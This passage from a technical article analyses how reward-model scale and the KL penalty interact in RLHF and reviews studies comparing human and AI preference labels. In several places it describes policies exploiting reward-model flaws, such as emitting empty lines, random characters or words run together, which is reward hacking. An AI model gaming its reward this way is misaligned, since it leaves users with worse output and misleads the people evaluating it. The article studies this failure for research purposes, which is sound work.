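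AlpacaFarm compared human labels with labels from a simulated pool, some of which were flipped, but people are inconsistent too. The values of q worked out earlier, each the probability that a labeller gives its usual answer, imply a rough reward scale for each kind of label, because a reward model that fits the labels perfectly separates the rewards of the two responses by log(q/(1 − q)). The last column assumes that a KL coefficient of 0.02 is correct for human labels and scales it in proportion to this gap.

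| Labels | q | Gap | β for the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.020 |
| Noisy pool | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.012 |
| Pool without flips | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.028 |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.92 | 2.44 | 0.049 |

This simplified calculation gets the direction of AlpacaFarm's change right but not its size. For the noisy pool's labels, it gives a coefficient a little over half the human one, whereas AlpacaFarm used a tenth. A reward model may also learn less from noisier labels, which would shrink its scores further, but a tenfold drop in scale from this seems unlikely. The simpler explanation is that the penalty was weak at both coefficients, so tuning could not determine either one precisely.

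The GPT-4 row needs the opposite correction, because labels this consistent produce wider reward gaps if the reward model can predict them. Knowing that labels are simulated is therefore not enough to decide whether to raise or lower β. Soft labels also affect the gap. In Constitutional AI, clamping them limited it to 0.41 on any labelled pair.

The scale can change even when the labels stay the same. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of OpenAI's summarisation work, trained reward models of three sizes on the same human labels. On the validation data, their scores had standard deviations of 1.66 (1 billion parameters), 1.36 (2.8 billion) and 1.91 (6.9 billion). By the Gaussian formula, a policy trained against the largest model would reach about twice the KL divergence of one trained against the middle model at the same β. These standard deviations were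 measured across summaries of many posts, so they only approximate the spread within a prompt. Still, changing the model size changed the scale about as much as the noisy pool's labels should have.

### Normalising the scores

The most direct remedy is to give every reward model the same scale. Ziegler and colleagues shifted and rescaled the scores so that the reference policy's responses had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In the Gaussian example, β = 0.1 then corresponds to a KL divergence of 50 nats, whichever labels the reward model was trained on. Stiennon and colleagues only shifted the mean to 0, which doesn't change the variance.

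Normalising the reward model's score before subtracting the KL penalty changes the balance between them. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) describes most open-source PPO code as doing this. Dividing the score and the penalty by the same number changes neither the balance nor the best policy. The optional "reward whitening" in *The N+ Implementation Details* seems to work mostly this way, because the rewards it rescales already contain the per-token penalty. Its main visible effect was shorter summaries, which won less often against the reference summaries. At equal length, policies trained with and without whitening did about equally well.

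Normalising reward scores can stabilise training without producing a better model. In *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025), PPO at first learned to earn high scores with empty lines, random characters and unfinished words, and the KL divergence rose sharply. Normalising the scores at the start of training made it stable, but learning was slow and the resulting model was no better than before. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports similar training curves with and without one form of reward scaling, and recommends combining normalisation with a loose limit on extreme scores.

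Most normalisation uses one standard deviation for all prompts, which combines variation within prompts with variation between them. Suppose the scores of responses to a given prompt have a spread of 0.4, and the average score varies between prompts with a spread of 0.9. The pooled standard deviation is √(0.16 + 0.81) = 0.98. After dividing by it, the spread within a prompt is only 0.41, so β = 0.1 allows about 8 nats of KL instead of the 50 it would allow if that spread were 1. Differences in average score between prompts don't affect the best policy, so they shouldn't affect the scale.

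A small spread in scores may also be justified. A reward model trained on a few hundred labels should give nearly equal scores to most responses, because it has learned little about which are better. Normalisation enlarges the differences between those scores until they are as large as those of a well-trained model.

### Adjusting β during training

Instead of fixing the scale, one can fix the KL divergence and let β follow. Ziegler and colleagues did this because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. At each update, their controller computes the relative error and changes β in proportion:

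e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1e)

With a target of 10 nats, a policy at 11 nats has an error of 0.1, and β rises by 1%. A policy at 15 nats has an error of 0.5, which is capped at 0.2, so β rises by 2%. The researchers chose targets of 10 nats for positive text and 6 nats for vivid descriptions. For summaries, they fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

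A controller like this makes the starting value of β unimportant in a long run, but a short run ends before β can change much. At 2% per update, a tenfold change in β takes about 115 updates. If β changes once per batch, Ziegler and colleagues' runs on positive text had nearly 2,000 updates, whereas 40 PPO steps in AlpacaFarm would have let β change by a factor of little more than two.

The controller also drives the KL divergence to its target when it shouldn't. If the reward model barely distinguishes between responses, training changes the policy little and its KL divergence stays below the target. The controller then keeps lowering β until small and possibly accidental differences in score move the policy to 10 nats anyway. Someone still has to choose the target, and the right one depends on how far the reward model can be trusted.

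### Limits on the reward and scaling within a group

A third remedy is to bound the reward, for example by passing each score through the sigmoid function so that it lies between 0 and 1. A policy does better than the reference policy on the penalised objective only if its gain in reward is larger than its KL penalty. That gain can't exceed 1, so the KL divergence of such a policy can't exceed 1/β, which is 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 50 nats at β = 0.02, regardless of how large the original scores were.

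Passing scores through a sigmoid shrinks the differences between high scores. Scores of 4 and 6 become 0.982 and 0.998, so a gap of 2 shrinks to less than 0.02. This helps if a score of 6 usually means that the policy has found a flaw in the reward model, but hurts if it means an excellent answer. Clipping scores at a maximum has a similar effect, but makes all scores above the limit equal.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is common in training reasoning models, rescales rewards separately for each prompt. It draws a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do rewards of 10, 20, 30 and 40, so multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the normalised values. The KL penalty is usually a separate term outside this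 division, so its coefficient β is in effect measured in standard deviations of reward. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had earlier normalised rewards by a running mean and standard deviation for each prompt, for models that generate images.

Normalizing rewards within each group avoids the problem of pooling, but it also turns rewards of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the reward model has correctly learned that four answers are about equally good, GRPO still trains as hard on them as on answers with large differences in reward. Dividing by the group's standard deviation is equivalent to using a smaller β for every prompt whose answers the reward model scores about equally. With scores from AI labels, those prompts may include many on which the labeller had no real preference but still had to choose.

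### Other penalties, and none

Sun and colleagues tested how much the penalty mattered in AlpacaFarm. They started from the published SFT model and the reward model trained on human labels, and ran PPO with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the network and trains small added matrices. These matrices had 0.2% as many parameters as the 7-billion-parameter model. They kept β at 0.02, varied the form of the penalty, and ran each version three times for 100 steps. AlpacaFarm's pool of simulated annotators then compared the trained models' outputs with Davinci003's.

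| Training | Penalty | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 37.0% |
| Published PPO model, all parameters | KL, negative values set to zero | 46.7% |
| LoRA | KL, negative values set to zero | 47.5% |
| LoRA | KL | 46.7% |
| LoRA | Squared log ratio | 47.1% |
| LoRA | Bregman estimate of KL | 49.0% |
| LoRA | Jensen–Shannon divergence | 49.8% |
| LoRA | None | 48.2% |

Removing the KL penalty did no harm. By step 180, the KL divergence was six times that with the standard penalty, but win rates were still between 47% and 49%. This supports the view that a β of 0.02 had little effect in AlpacaFarm, though the evidence covers only LoRA. Sun and colleagues suspect that freezing most of the network is enough to restrain the policy, but they lacked the hardware to train all the parameters without a penalty.

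The choice of penalty made a difference of at most three points, compared with about six for a setting that controls the size of LoRA's changes to the network.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each policy with the average of the two, did best. This doesn't make it a better kind of penalty, because a KL penalty with a smaller coefficient might have done as well. For two similar distributions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only about a quarter as large as the KL divergence, so the same coefficient penalises the policy less. Sun and colleagues' other results are consistent with this, since win rates peaked at moderate KL divergences and fell as policies moved further from the reference policy.

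The win rates also call for caution because the simulated labellers that judge answers in AlpacaFarm prefer longer ones, and policies with weaker penalties wrote longer answers. When asked for biographies, the LoRA policy averaged 171 tokens with the KL penalty, 199 with the Jensen–Shannon penalty and 218 with no penalty. An automated fact-checker found 39.4%, 38.2% and 38.4% of their claims correct, respectively, compared with 39.7% for the SFT model and 34.5% for the published PPO model. The KL penalty lowered the win rate by a percentage point or two, though part of that difference may be due to length, and it may have prevented a one-point loss of accuracy.

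### What rescaling cannot repair

None of these remedies changes the order in which a reward model ranks two responses. If response B is worse than response A but scores one point higher, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of B over A by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 22,000 at β = 0.1. A larger β makes this increase smaller, but any positive β still raises the odds of the worse response.

The Gaussian example can separate the two problems. Let true quality have a standard deviation of s across the reference policy's responses, and a correlation of ρ with the reward model's scores. If quality and score are jointly Gaussian, the best policy's gain in quality is

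ρ s σ/β = ρ s √(2 KL).

At a given KL divergence, the scale has dropped out and only the correlation remains. Now imagine a comparison at β = 0.1, with s = 1, between these reward models:

| Labels | ρ | σ | β | KL | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 50 | 6.0 |
| Simulated | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 8 | 2.0 |
| Simulated, β adjusted | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 50 | 5.0 |

Human labels appear three times as good as simulated labels at the same β, but their advantage at the same KL divergence is 20%, which is the true difference in correlation. Comparing at a fixed β can also make a worse set of labels look better if it happens to produce larger scores.

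In an early comparison, Ziegler and colleagues trained one policy on 5,000 human labels for positive text and another on the score of a sentiment classifier that had learned from Amazon reviews. People preferred the policy trained on human labels in 77% of cases, a difference too large to attribute to reward scale. The researchers controlled the KL divergence in these experiments, so the more likely cause is that positive product reviews are a poor guide to what makes a passage of fiction happy.

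*The N+ Implementation Details* reports a case where the reward model's errors mattered more than the scale of its scores. With β at 0.05, two runs of the 1-billion-parameter model ended at KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats. They earned more penalised reward than the other runs, but a GPT judge preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policies had learned to run words together without spaces. The spread of this reward model's scores was between those of the two larger models, but its choices matched GPT-3.5's only about 40% of the time, compared with 73% and 77% for the larger ones. The policy was also smaller, so the reward model may not be the only cause.

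In the Gaussian example, quality never falls as KL divergence grows, but a KL penalty can fail with the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues (2024) study in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Suppose that responses with an error of about x have a probability of x^(−3) under the reference policy. An error of 10,000 points then has a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that writes such a response 1% of the time and is otherwise unchanged has a KL divergence of 0.22 nats, and its average score is 100 points higher. Larger errors raise the score in proportion but add to the KL divergence only logarithmically, so for any β, a large enough error raises the score by more than the penalty. Z in the formula for the best policy is therefore infinite, and no best policy exists.

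If the reward model's errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, a policy gains little by occasionally writing responses with huge errors. Writing a response with a 100-point error 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by about 50 nats and raise the average score by only one point. The best argument for bounding the reward is that it stops the average score from growing without limit. But bounding doesn't correct the ranking, so a response with an absurdly large error stays at or near the top.

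### Small spread and slow training

The spread of the scores also affects how fast a policy learns. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the bound is ten times higher. It applies to gains in true quality as well as in the reward model's score.

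A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, so high accuracy does not prevent problems with their scale. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can train a policy arbitrarily slowly, while one that ranks almost every pair wrongly raises true quality sooner. This happens when the inaccurate model gives a high score to a good response that the policy already writes fairly often. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on an imperfect reward model with higher variance than the true reward sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward.

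Multiplying all scores by c multiplies their variance by c², but Razin and colleagues normalised their reward models to remove such differences, so their result is not about simple rescaling. The reward models still differ in which responses they separate. A reward model may score sensible answers far above gibberish but give all sensible answers nearly the same score. Normalised over a mixed set of responses, it has the same variance as any other reward model, but its scores barely vary across the responses of a competent policy, which writes no gibberish. The same reward model can therefore suit one policy and not another.

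So when two kinds of labels are compared after the same number of training steps, the policies may differ because one learned more slowly from its reward model, even if its labels were no worse. Changing β changes the policy that training converges to but has little effect on how fast it gets there. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps, and PPO's rescaled advantages should offset some of the slowdown, so the size of the slowdown in practice has to be measured.

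### How recent work sets β or drops it

Recent papers mostly treat the penalty as one option among several. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, list studies that dropped the reference policy, for example in training that controls for length or uses rewards that a program can verify. They conclude that whether to use the penalty depends on the task. Dropping it is reasonable for mathematics problems with checkable answers, where the reward has few errors to exploit, but harder to justify for reward models trained on preference labels.

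He and colleagues' own method adds a penalty for moving away from the current policy to the usual one for moving away from the starting model. With a share α of the penalty on the starting model, each update has the best policy

π_new ∝ π_start^α × π_current^(1−α) × e^(r/β).

If training continues until the policy stops changing, π_new equals π_current, and solving for it gives π ∝ π_start × e^(r/(αβ)). This is the ordinary formula with αβ in place of β. Splitting the penalty equally (α = 0.5) at β = 0.1 therefore leads to the same final policy as an ordinary penalty at 0.05, so any advantage of splitting must come from how the policy changes during training.

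He and colleagues report such an advantage. In a helpfulness test judged by Qwen2-72B, ordinary PPO beat the starting model 81% of the time, and the versions with two penalties beat it 88% and 90% of the time. More usefully, they also plotted reward against KL divergence and found higher reward at the same divergence, with the gap widening as divergence increased. A weaker penalty alone would not produce that result. However, the reward plotted is still a reward model's score, which over-optimisation also raises.

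Other methods vary the penalty across preference pairs or tokens. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) chooses β for each labelled pair during direct preference optimisation, based on estimates of how policies trained with a slightly higher or lower β would treat that pair. It then moves the baseline β to the batch average. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weakens the penalty on tokens where the earlier model was uncertain. This did slightly better than a uniform penalty on an arithmetic task, but the error margins were wide and, according to the paper, the best settings may differ greatly on other problems.

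### Choosing β for a comparison of labels

A fair comparison of human and simulated labels starts with measuring the spread of each reward model's scores. One can draw, say, 16 responses from the reference policy for each of several hundred prompts, compute the variance of the scores within each prompt, and take the square root of the average variance. The samples should come from the reference policy because the labelled dataset may contain responses that the policy would never write.

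The next step is to choose a KL budget K and compute a first guess for the penalty, β = σ/√(2K), where σ is the spread of the reward scores. For a budget of 10 nats, this gives 0.22 for a spread of 1 and 0.09 for a spread of 0.4. Because real scores aren't Gaussian and PPO may not reach the best policy, the guess is only good enough to set the middle of a sweep. A sensible sweep also includes values three and ten times higher and lower, with more than one random seed at each value.

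Every run should save several checkpoints and record the measured KL divergence and average response length of each. People who did not supply the training labels should judge the responses. Plotting win rate against KL divergence gives one curve for each kind of label, so the policies can be compared at the same divergence, such as 5, 10 and 20 nats. If two policies differed at the same β but their curves coincide, the difference came from the reward scale. If one curve is higher throughout, its labels steer the policy towards better responses. The curves' peaks should also be compared, because a reward model with fewer errors can tolerate more optimisation, and comparing the policies only at 10 nats would hide that advantage.

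## Google's comparison of AI feedback and human feedback

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google study of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), came closer than Constitutional AI or AlpacaFarm to changing only the labels. The researchers took pairs of responses that people had already compared, had a language model label the same pairs, and trained one policy on each set of labels. Other people liked the two policies about equally for summaries and helpfulness, and rated the policy trained on AI labels more harmless.

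### The same pairs, labelled twice

For summarisation, the researchers used the 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries that OpenAI released with Stiennon and colleagues' work. For dialogue, they used two of Anthropic's datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness, with over 40,000 training comparisons each. The AI labeller was PaLM 2 L, the large version of a 2023 Google model. The reward models and policies all started from versions of PaLM 2 XS, the extra-small model.

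For summaries, PaLM 2 L read a definition of a good summary, explained which of the two was better, and then chose "1" or "2". Its probabilities for the two answers gave a soft label. It then repeated the task with the summaries in the opposite order, and the researchers averaged the results. If the model gives summary A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when A comes second, the label is 0.6, which implies a reward gap of 0.41, compared with 2.20 from the first order alone. If the model always strongly favours the first position, the averaged labels are near 0.5, so the bias produces a near tie instead of a wrong answer. The human labels recorded only which summary the person chose, not a probability.

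The policies then learned by REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO, with the objective

J = (1 − β) E[r] − β KL.

Dividing the objective by 1 − β gives the usual form, with a KL coefficient of β/(1 − β). Lee and colleagues used a β of 0.05, which gives a coefficient of 0.053, so the extra factor makes little difference. They report the same β for both kinds of label, which is fair only if the two reward models had similar scales.

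### What people preferred

Evaluators ranked the policies' responses to the same input, without ties. The figures in brackets are estimates for responses of equal length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| AI-label policy against SFT | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human-label policy against SFT | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI-label against human-label policy | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

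Summaries from the policy trained on AI labels averaged 164 characters, compared with 161 for the policy trained on human labels and 132 for the SFT model. To correct for the difference in length, the researchers fitted a curve that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, and used its predicted win rate for summaries of equal length. The correction removed more than half of each policy's lead over the SFT model on summaries. It may overcorrect, since a longer summary can also cover more of the post.

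For harmlessness, evaluators rated each response individually as harmful or harmless, because many responses were equally safe. They judged 88% of the AI-label policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-label policy and 64% for the SFT model. After correcting for length, the rates were 91%, 78% and 64%.

The 12-point lead on harmlessness is statistically significant, but a refusal also counts as harmless, and the evaluators did not rate how helpful these responses were. The policy may have become safer, more evasive or both. Noise in the human labels could also have contributed to the lead. The reward model trained on those labels predicted only 72% of held-out labels from the same source, the lowest figure for human labels across the three tasks.

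The researchers also read summaries from both policies. The human-label policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as the age of a post's author, while the AI-label policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences. In a blind test on 70 posts, ratings of accuracy, coverage and coherence did not differ significantly.

### What a tie can show

A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real but too small for the test to detect. Lee and colleagues collected about 2,000 sets of responses in total, each rated by three people, but do not say how many were used in each comparison. In one of their tests, the difference between win rates of 71% and 68% had a p-value of 0.07. This implies roughly 1,500 ratings per policy, though the percentages are rounded, so the number could be anywhere from 900 to 3,500.

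Three people rated each set and tended to agree, so the 1,500 ratings may carry as little information as 500 independent ones. The 95% interval for the 50% result on summaries would then run from about 46% to 54%, compared with 47.5% to 52.5% if all the ratings were independent.

The test therefore rules out a large lead such as 60 to 40, but not a modest lead for either side. With the length-corrected figure of 47%, the wider interval has a lower end of about 43%. In AlpacaFarm, training on human labels gave a 55% win rate against a common opponent, compared with 50% for GPT-4 labels, which corresponds to about 55 to 45 in a direct comparison. Google's result on summaries is compatible with a gap of that size.

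These intervals also don't account for variation between training runs and between evaluations. A policy trained on labels from the same PaLM 2 L prompt beat the SFT model 71% of the time in the main test and 67% in another. That four-point difference is twice the difference between the policies trained on AI labels and on human labels.

### Choices that could favour one side

To choose each policy's final checkpoint, the researchers took four checkpoints with high reward-model scores, used a language model to compare each one's responses with the SFT model's, and read about a dozen examples themselves. Using a language model may have put the human-label policy at a disadvantage, since the checkpoint it rates highest may not be the one people prefer. It would also tend to make the two policies more alike.

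The summarisation reward models also started from different checkpoints. The one for AI labels started from the SFT model, as the policy did, and the one for human labels started from PaLM 2 XS before that fine-tuning. The researchers chose whichever start gave higher accuracy on human labels, and the choice changed accuracy by only about one point. Its effect on the policy could be larger. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes PPO runs in which high-scoring reward models often failed to improve a policy that had a different starting point. But those reward models came from a separately trained branch of the Llama family, a bigger mismatch than Google's. On helpfulness, both reward models started from the same checkpoint and the policies still tied, so a tie can occur without the mismatch.

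The choice of judges gave human labels no advantage here, although it probably did in AlpacaFarm. OpenAI and Anthropic had employed the labelers years earlier, while the evaluators worked for the Google study. This is a fairer test of general quality, and it may be one reason why human labels did less well here.

The tasks were also easy for a labeller to judge. Summaries had at most 128 tokens, and the dialogue tasks asked for a single reply. The researchers tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but left it out because neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement after the length correction. The results therefore cover tasks on which this training method already worked with human labels. They provide little evidence about long reports, difficult code or specialist advice, where human and AI labellers might both miss errors.

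### Less accurate reward models, equally good policies

On held-out human labels, the reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate in every task.

| Task | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Helpfulness | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% |

It is puzzling that an eight-point accuracy gap on helpfulness led to no visible difference between the policies. The test probably explains part of the gap. The held-out labels came from the same people as the human training labels, so a reward model trained on those people's choices could score higher by learning their particular tastes, which the new evaluators may not have shared. Accuracy also counts every pair equally. If people split 53 to 47 over two summaries, picking the less popular one counts as an error, but learning from that error barely makes a policy worse.

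Another likely reason is that none of the labelled responses came from PaLM 2. OpenAI and Anthropic had collected them from their own models. A reward model that is accurate on such pairs can be less accurate on responses the policy writes. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on pairs from an existing dataset and another only on the policy's own responses, with labels from a gold model. The first ranked 76% of the dataset's pairs correctly but only 59% of the policy's. The second ranked 63% of the dataset's pairs and 66% of the policy's correctly. Reward models that were accurate only on the dataset trained the policy poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation.

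Higher reward model accuracy may also stop improving the policy beyond a certain point. *RewardBench 2* reports PPO runs with 17 reward models on one 8-billion-parameter policy. Among reward models that matched the policy's starting point and training prompts, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies of about the same quality. Only the weakest reward models produced noticeably worse policies. However, the paper measured quality by average performance on tasks such as mathematics and factual questions, not by human preference.

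Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured the link between accuracy and policy quality more directly. They trained ten reward models on copies of one dataset with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model in turn served as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.61 for PPO and 0.75 for best-of-n. Proxies with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies. These reward models differed only in random label flips, so the link could be weaker still when the labels come from people and a language model, which also differ in bias.

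Wen and colleagues' results partly conflict with the explanation based on the policy's own responses. When they measured accuracy on responses from the model they were training, the correlation rose only to 0.65 for PPO and fell to 0.64 for best-of-n. The quality of the compared responses mattered more than which model had written them.

Other evidence suggests that accuracy matters. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared tests of reward models with the votes that people later gave to the fine-tuned language models. Accuracy on human preferences predicted those votes better than any other measure. This fits with Google's tie if accuracy separates good reward models from bad ones but does little to distinguish models five points apart. Google's reward models might also have differed more under best-of-n, which depends only on how they rank the responses. Razin and colleagues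 prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n.

### Two prompts in the reverse order

In a smaller experiment, Lee and colleagues had a language model label the summaries using two prompts, then trained a policy on each set of labels. The short prompt only asked which summary was better, while the detailed one also defined quality and asked the model to reason before choosing.

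| Measure | Short prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller's agreement with people | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 77.9% | 74.2% |
| Policy's win rate over SFT | 63% | 67% |

In a direct comparison, people preferred the detailed-prompt policy 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length. Ranking the two policies by the accuracy of their reward models would have put this one second, while ranking them by how often the AI labeller agreed with people would have put it first.

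The two measures used different pairs. The researchers calculated the labeller's agreement only on summaries where the human label was highly confident. The detailed prompt may have produced better labels for clear cases and worse ones for close cases, which matter less to the policy. (The same filter makes the 78% look better than it is beside the 73–77% agreement between people that the researchers cite for the whole dataset.)

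Another possible explanation is reward scale. In Constitutional AI, having the model reason before choosing pushed its soft labels towards 0 and 1. If the same happened here, the reward model trained on the detailed prompt's labels would have had wider reward gaps, and at a fixed β its policy would have moved further from the SFT model. Comparing the policies at equal KL divergence could distinguish the two explanations. Neither is secure, because only one policy was trained per prompt.

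Training a reward model on both AI and human labels for summaries did not help either. The resulting policy beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, and the difference was not significant. The researchers suggest that using far more AI labels, or training on AI labels first and human labels afterwards, might do better, and later work has tried other combinations.

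### Smaller labellers and position bias

The researchers also used smaller versions of PaLM 2 to label summaries, and measured how often each one chose the same position after the two summaries were swapped. The last column gives a rough estimate of how often the labeller agrees with people on the remaining pairs, assuming that it does no better than chance on the pairs where it chose the same position both times.

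| Labeller | Agreement with people | Same position both times | Implied agreement on other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% | 84% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% | 80% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% | 79% |

The smallest model chose the same position regardless of the summaries' order more often than chance. In those cases it chose the second summary 99% of the time, whereas the largest model usually chose the first. If the assumption is about right, position bias explains most of the difference between the smallest labeller and the other two. When the smallest model judged the content, it did almost as well as PaLM 2 S.

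Labels from PaLM 2 XS were still useful. A policy of the same size trained on them beat the SFT model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for labels from PaLM 2 L. After correcting for length, both figures were 59%. Averaging over both orders of the responses may explain why the small model's labels were useful, since it would have turned many of its position-driven choices into near-ties, which weaken the reward without making it favour worse responses.

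For one prompt, the researchers sampled 16 explanations per pair and averaged the resulting labels. Agreement with people fell from 78.0% with a single explanation at temperature 0 to 76.2% with 16 at temperature 0.3, and to 72.8% at 1.0. The sampled explanations were probably worse. One credited a summary with a diagnosis that only the other summary mentioned. The averaged labels could still have been better calibrated, because agreement doesn't measure calibration.

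### Scoring responses without a reward model

Lee and colleagues also tried using the labeller's scores directly as the reward. During training, PaLM 2 XS rated each response from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the ten possible scores, weighted by the model's probability for each, and rescaled the result to lie between −1 and 1. For example, if the model gives 7 and 8 a probability of one half each, the average is 7.5, which a linear rescaling would turn into a reward of 0.44.

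For summaries, this policy beat the SFT model 74% of the time. People preferred it 60% of the time, or 56% after the length correction, to the policy whose reward model was trained on labels from the same PaLM 2 XS. For helpfulness, the labeller and the starting policy were the same model, and the trained policy still beat the SFT model 66% of the time, so a model can judge responses well enough to improve its own.

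The researchers attribute the gain to removing the reward model, which was an imperfect copy of the labeller and could go out of date. But direct scoring also eliminated the small labeller's worst bias, position bias, because the labeller saw only one response at a time. And it bounded the scores, so any policy that beats the SFT model on the penalised objective must be within 2 × 0.95/0.05 = 38 nats of that model. A labeller that scores directly can still have blind spots that the policy can exploit, and it has to run on every response during training.

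### Reward models that go stale

A reward model goes stale when the policy starts to write responses unlike those in the labelled data. Gao and colleagues saw this as the main cause of over-optimisation. In Google's experiments, the mismatch existed from the start because other companies' models had written the labelled responses. It affected both kinds of label and may have limited both policies in similar ways.

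One remedy is to collect new labels on the policy's current responses. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead reuse the old labels and give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. For responses A and B, the weight is

w = [π_now(A) × π_now(B)] / [π_start(A) × π_start(B)].

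If training has made response A twice as likely and response B three times as likely, the pair counts six times as much in the reward model's loss. This weight is the ratio of the pair's probability under the current policy to its probability under the starting policy. The probability of the judge's choice cancels out because it doesn't depend on which policy wrote the responses. With unlimited data, the weighted loss gives the best reward model of its kind for the current policy, while the ordinary loss gives the best one for the starting policy.

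Their method trains a policy, retrains the reward model with these weights, and repeats. At each stage, it makes the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. They tested it on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model and a gold reward model as judge. Ordinary PPO reached a win rate of 62.9% against the reference summaries, and three stages of their method reached 73.6% with the same amount of training. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the labels and judged the results, their method raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%. Gains on a chatbot task were only about three or four points.

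The weights may have contributed little. Response probabilities are products over many tokens, so the raw weights vary enormously, and Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 to keep training stable. With this exponent, even a pair that has become a billion times less likely has a weight of 0.98. In a separate single-run test, PPO scored 59.6%, PPO with only the new KL reference 67.5%, and the full method 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Most of the gain from two stages therefore came from moving the reference policy. Lowering β in ordinary PPO also helped, but less than the full method.

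The correction also requires the probability that the starting policy gave each labelled response, and it assumes that this policy wrote the responses, which isn't true of Google's datasets. For data like these, labelling the policy's current responses is more practical, and AI labels make it affordable. Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, a comparison of two summaries cost $0.06 from an AI and $0.67 from a human.

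## Public preference datasets trained under one recipe

Google's researchers could compare human labels with AI labels because both covered the same pairs. Developers of open models usually choose among public preference datasets, which different groups collected for different purposes. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same model separately on 14 of these datasets, using a fixed recipe. The highest scores came from datasets labelled by language models, but the datasets also differ in other ways, and the labeller is often not the largest difference.

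### One model, fourteen datasets

The starting model was Tülu 2 13B, a version of Meta's Llama 2 that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained it on each dataset with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model. DPO treats the policy as the best one for some reward, which the earlier formula for the best policy gives up to a term that is the same for both responses to a prompt. That term cancels from the gap between their rewards, so the Bradley–Terry loss applies to the policy directly:

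−log sigmoid(β log[π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)]).

Ivison and colleagues set β to 0.01 and made three passes through each dataset. At that β, the loss on a pair with 90% label agreement is lowest when the log ratios of its two responses differ by 2.20/0.01 = 220 nats. This is a loose constraint, so how far a policy moves probably depends a good deal on how many pairs it trains on.

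The researchers scored every policy on 11 benchmarks covering six skills. Truthfulness is the share of answers that two GPT-based classifiers rate as both true and informative. Safety combines a test for toxic text with a test of whether the policy refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones. The average includes factual knowledge, but the table leaves it out. Every policy scored within a point of the SFT model on that skill.

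| Dataset | Source | Pairs | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Following instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| SHP-2 | Web votes | 500,000 | 47.7 | 40.3 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| StackExchange | Web votes | 500,000 | 46.8 | 39.6 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| PRM800k | Human | 6,949 | 49.7 | 46.6 | 54.7 | 91.9 | 43.4 | 56.9 |
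| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Human | 20,465 | 50.2 | 45.9 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Human | 34,269 | 50.4 | 37.7 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
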